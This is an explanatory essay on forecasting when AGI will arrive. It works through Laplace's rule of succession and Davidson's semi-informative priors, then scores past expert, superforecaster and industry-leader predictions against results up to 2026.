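### What seventy years without success imply

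In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that all values of that chance initially seemed equally likely. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the proportion of successes.

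For AGI, each year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 is a trial, and by 2026 there had been 70 failures. Adding the two imaginary trials, one of them a success, makes 72, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72. The chance of failure is 71/72 in the first year, 72/73 in the second if the first fails, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 71/81, the chance that all ten years fail. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. It is 22% over twenty years and reaches 50% only after 71 years.

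The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts.

| First serious attempts | Years of failure by 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945, the first electronic computers | 81 | 11% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth meeting | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27% |
| 2012, the breakthrough in neural networks | 14 | 40% |

A later start gives a higher estimate, but it can also be justified. If no program could have produced AGI on the computers of the 1960s, the failures of Simon and Minsky are very weak evidence about the chances of people with modern machines. But nobody knows when success first became possible, so anyone who wants a high estimate can choose a recent year.

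Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more basic fault in Laplace's rule. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before there is any evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is bolder than anything Simon said. With one trial a day instead of one a year, the chance for the first year rises to 99.7%, although the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 hardly changes.

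Davidson kept the method but chose a more sensible starting point. He looked at how long people had taken to build other ambitious technologies, transform society with an invention and settle famous mathematical conjectures. From this he estimated that the chance of AGI in the first year of research was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and he used 1 in 300 as his central case.

How much the failures matter depends on the chance of success assumed for the first year. Under Laplace's rule, which sets that chance at 1 in 2, seventy years of failure reduce the chance of success within the next ten years from 91% to 12%. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300, the same seventy years reduce it from 3.2% to 2.6%. Anyone who shared Minsky's confidence should therefore have changed their mind a good deal, but anyone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries has learned almost nothing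 from its absence.

Davidson also defined trials by effort instead of years. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put into AI, and in another it was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. His results give the chance of AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, starting in 2000 |
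| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' time | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting trials by effort instead of by years raises the estimated chance of AGI because research and computing power have been growing fast, so the coming years contain more trials than the same number of past years. As a simple example, if people do as much AI research in the next ten years as in the previous seventy, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 50% when applied to hours of research, compared with 12% when applied to years.

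Davidson combined his versions into a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and thought anything from 1% to 18% defensible. He concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by that date. A person could go much below 5% only if they had believed, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

None of these figures is a forecast comparable to Simon's or anyone else's, because the method deliberately ignores what machines can already do. It would give the same answer even if the best program in 2026 were still the Logic Theorist. The method is useful for showing how much other evidence a forecaster needs. Raising the probability from 12% to 50% would take evidence about seven times as likely if AGI were coming within ten years as if it were not, and raising it from 12% to 90% would take evidence about 64 times as likely. I could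 believe that recent progress justifies the first increase, but I doubt that any evidence now available justifies the second.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI that is still open. But forecasters have made many predictions about smaller advances since 2016. For judging whether people in the field expect too much, the errors in those predictions are a more recent guide than Simon's.

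In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander later graded the answers and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, because no program had yet beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

The researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached five more about three months later, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. No milestone could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest date they had given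 was 2024. He suspected that many respondents had chosen a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date, as people may also have done when they said that AGI was twenty years away.

Forecasters with proven skill were surprised too. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, predicted AI scores on two sets of exam questions in a 2021 contest. They expected the best model to score 57% on academic and professional subjects by June 2022, and it scored 68%. They expected about 13% on competition mathematics and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. In another contest, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. By 2025, training Grok 4 had probably cost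 more than twice that.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran that second contest in 2022, reported a similar surprise in mathematics. Its superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts had given it 8.6%. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

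Forecasters have not erred in this direction about everything. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He found no bias overall, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Forecasts for 2025 were similarly mixed. Epoch AI compared the results with the predictions of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AGI soon.

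| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
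| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even this group, which was about as enthusiastic as any, predicted only half the actual revenue. But it greatly overestimated how much the public would worry. Members who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy about next year's benchmarks could not be used to tell whose date for AGI was better.

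### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Progress has so far been slower than in the best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one of its authors gives his median date for AGI as 2031 when the scenario appeared, 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. Part of this delay came from correcting mistakes in the group's own model. In late 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

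*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, shows a poor record for prominent individuals. In September 2026 it counted five settled forecasts, of which only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had succeeded. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of the end of radiologists, Dario Amodei's of AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's of AI agents joining the workforce that year. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and the site looks for the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful.

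Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a small margin. What the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favours his earlier view, although he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

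These scores do not contradict one another. A leader who promises something in six months and delivers it in twelve fails on the ledger but is roughly right by Todd's measure. Simon's forecast of a chess champion would fail on both, because it took forty years to come true instead of ten.

### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of AGI differ as widely as ever. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the largest survey, the fourth in Grace's series. AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 researchers' addresses in December 2024, analysed 1,580 replies and published the results in September 2026. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave an even chance that all *occupations* could be automated by 2098.

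The 56-year gap between the forecasts for machines doing every task and every job is hard to defend, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2016 the gap was 77 years. Many respondents evidently had no settled opinion, as Alexander noted of the earlier survey, and formed one partly in response to the wording of the question.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in April and May 2026. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score such forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI as outdoing the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work,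 at no more than five times the human cost.

People at or near the leading companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that it was two to three years away, after saying three to five earlier in the year, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His suggested test is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

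| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace an AI company's programmers | 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
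| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Non-physical work at the level of top professionals | 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

Part of the disagreement is about what the forecasters mean. Kokotajlo's automated programmer could exist for years before a machine that does every job. Nobody will be able to say in 2027 whether the State of AI Report was right, because its author, the investor Nathan Benaich, did not define AGI. Lee complains about this but credits Benaich with scoring his other predictions every year. Of last year's ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

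But differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were announcing. thezvi thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below half.

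The surveys contradict the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. The date by which researchers gave AGI an even chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. If the wait had stayed constant, the date would have moved eight years later over that period, but it moved 19 years earlier. The wait in the latest round was still 18 years, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular among forecasters.

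### How much the early record can bear

The early failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date that rests on the forecaster's reputation. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, but their knowledge did not help them predict when it would succeed. The failures are also a good reason to ask forecasters exactly what they expect and why they think the remaining work requires no new ideas.

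The early failures are a poor reason to add a fixed number of years to other people's forecasts. There were very few failed forecasts, they all failed because the same thing was missing for a long time, and the people who made them were unusually optimistic. In 2021 or 2022, adding years to forecasts about language models would have made them less accurate, because most already predicted progress that was too slow.

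Forecasters now also have measurements of progress, whereas Simon in 1957 could point to the speed of research but not measure it. METR, an American research organisation, estimates the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026 the newest models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

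A measured trend is better evidence than a handful of impressive programs, but a forecaster who relies on one can still commit the first-step fallacy. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with clear goals and quick feedback. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, where a high score does not show that a machine could do an AI researcher's job. A forecaster who extends the trend to AGI still has to argue that it holds for the rest of human work.

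Scoring forecasts has also helped, mainly by making bad ones harder to forget. It has not yet identified anyone who can predict when AGI will arrive, because the forecasts people can score cover only a year or two and concern much smaller developments.

Forecasters now have a far greater commercial interest in optimism than those of the 1960s, who wanted grants. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei run laboratories that need enormous investment, and short forecasts help to attract it. They also see unreleased systems before anyone else, so their forecasts may contain real information as well as salesmanship. Todd's scores give a rough idea of how far to correct their forecasts without relying on the record from 1957. Nobody has shown that forecasts of AGI slip by the same proportion as their forecasts for the next six months, but if they do, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine,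 and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.
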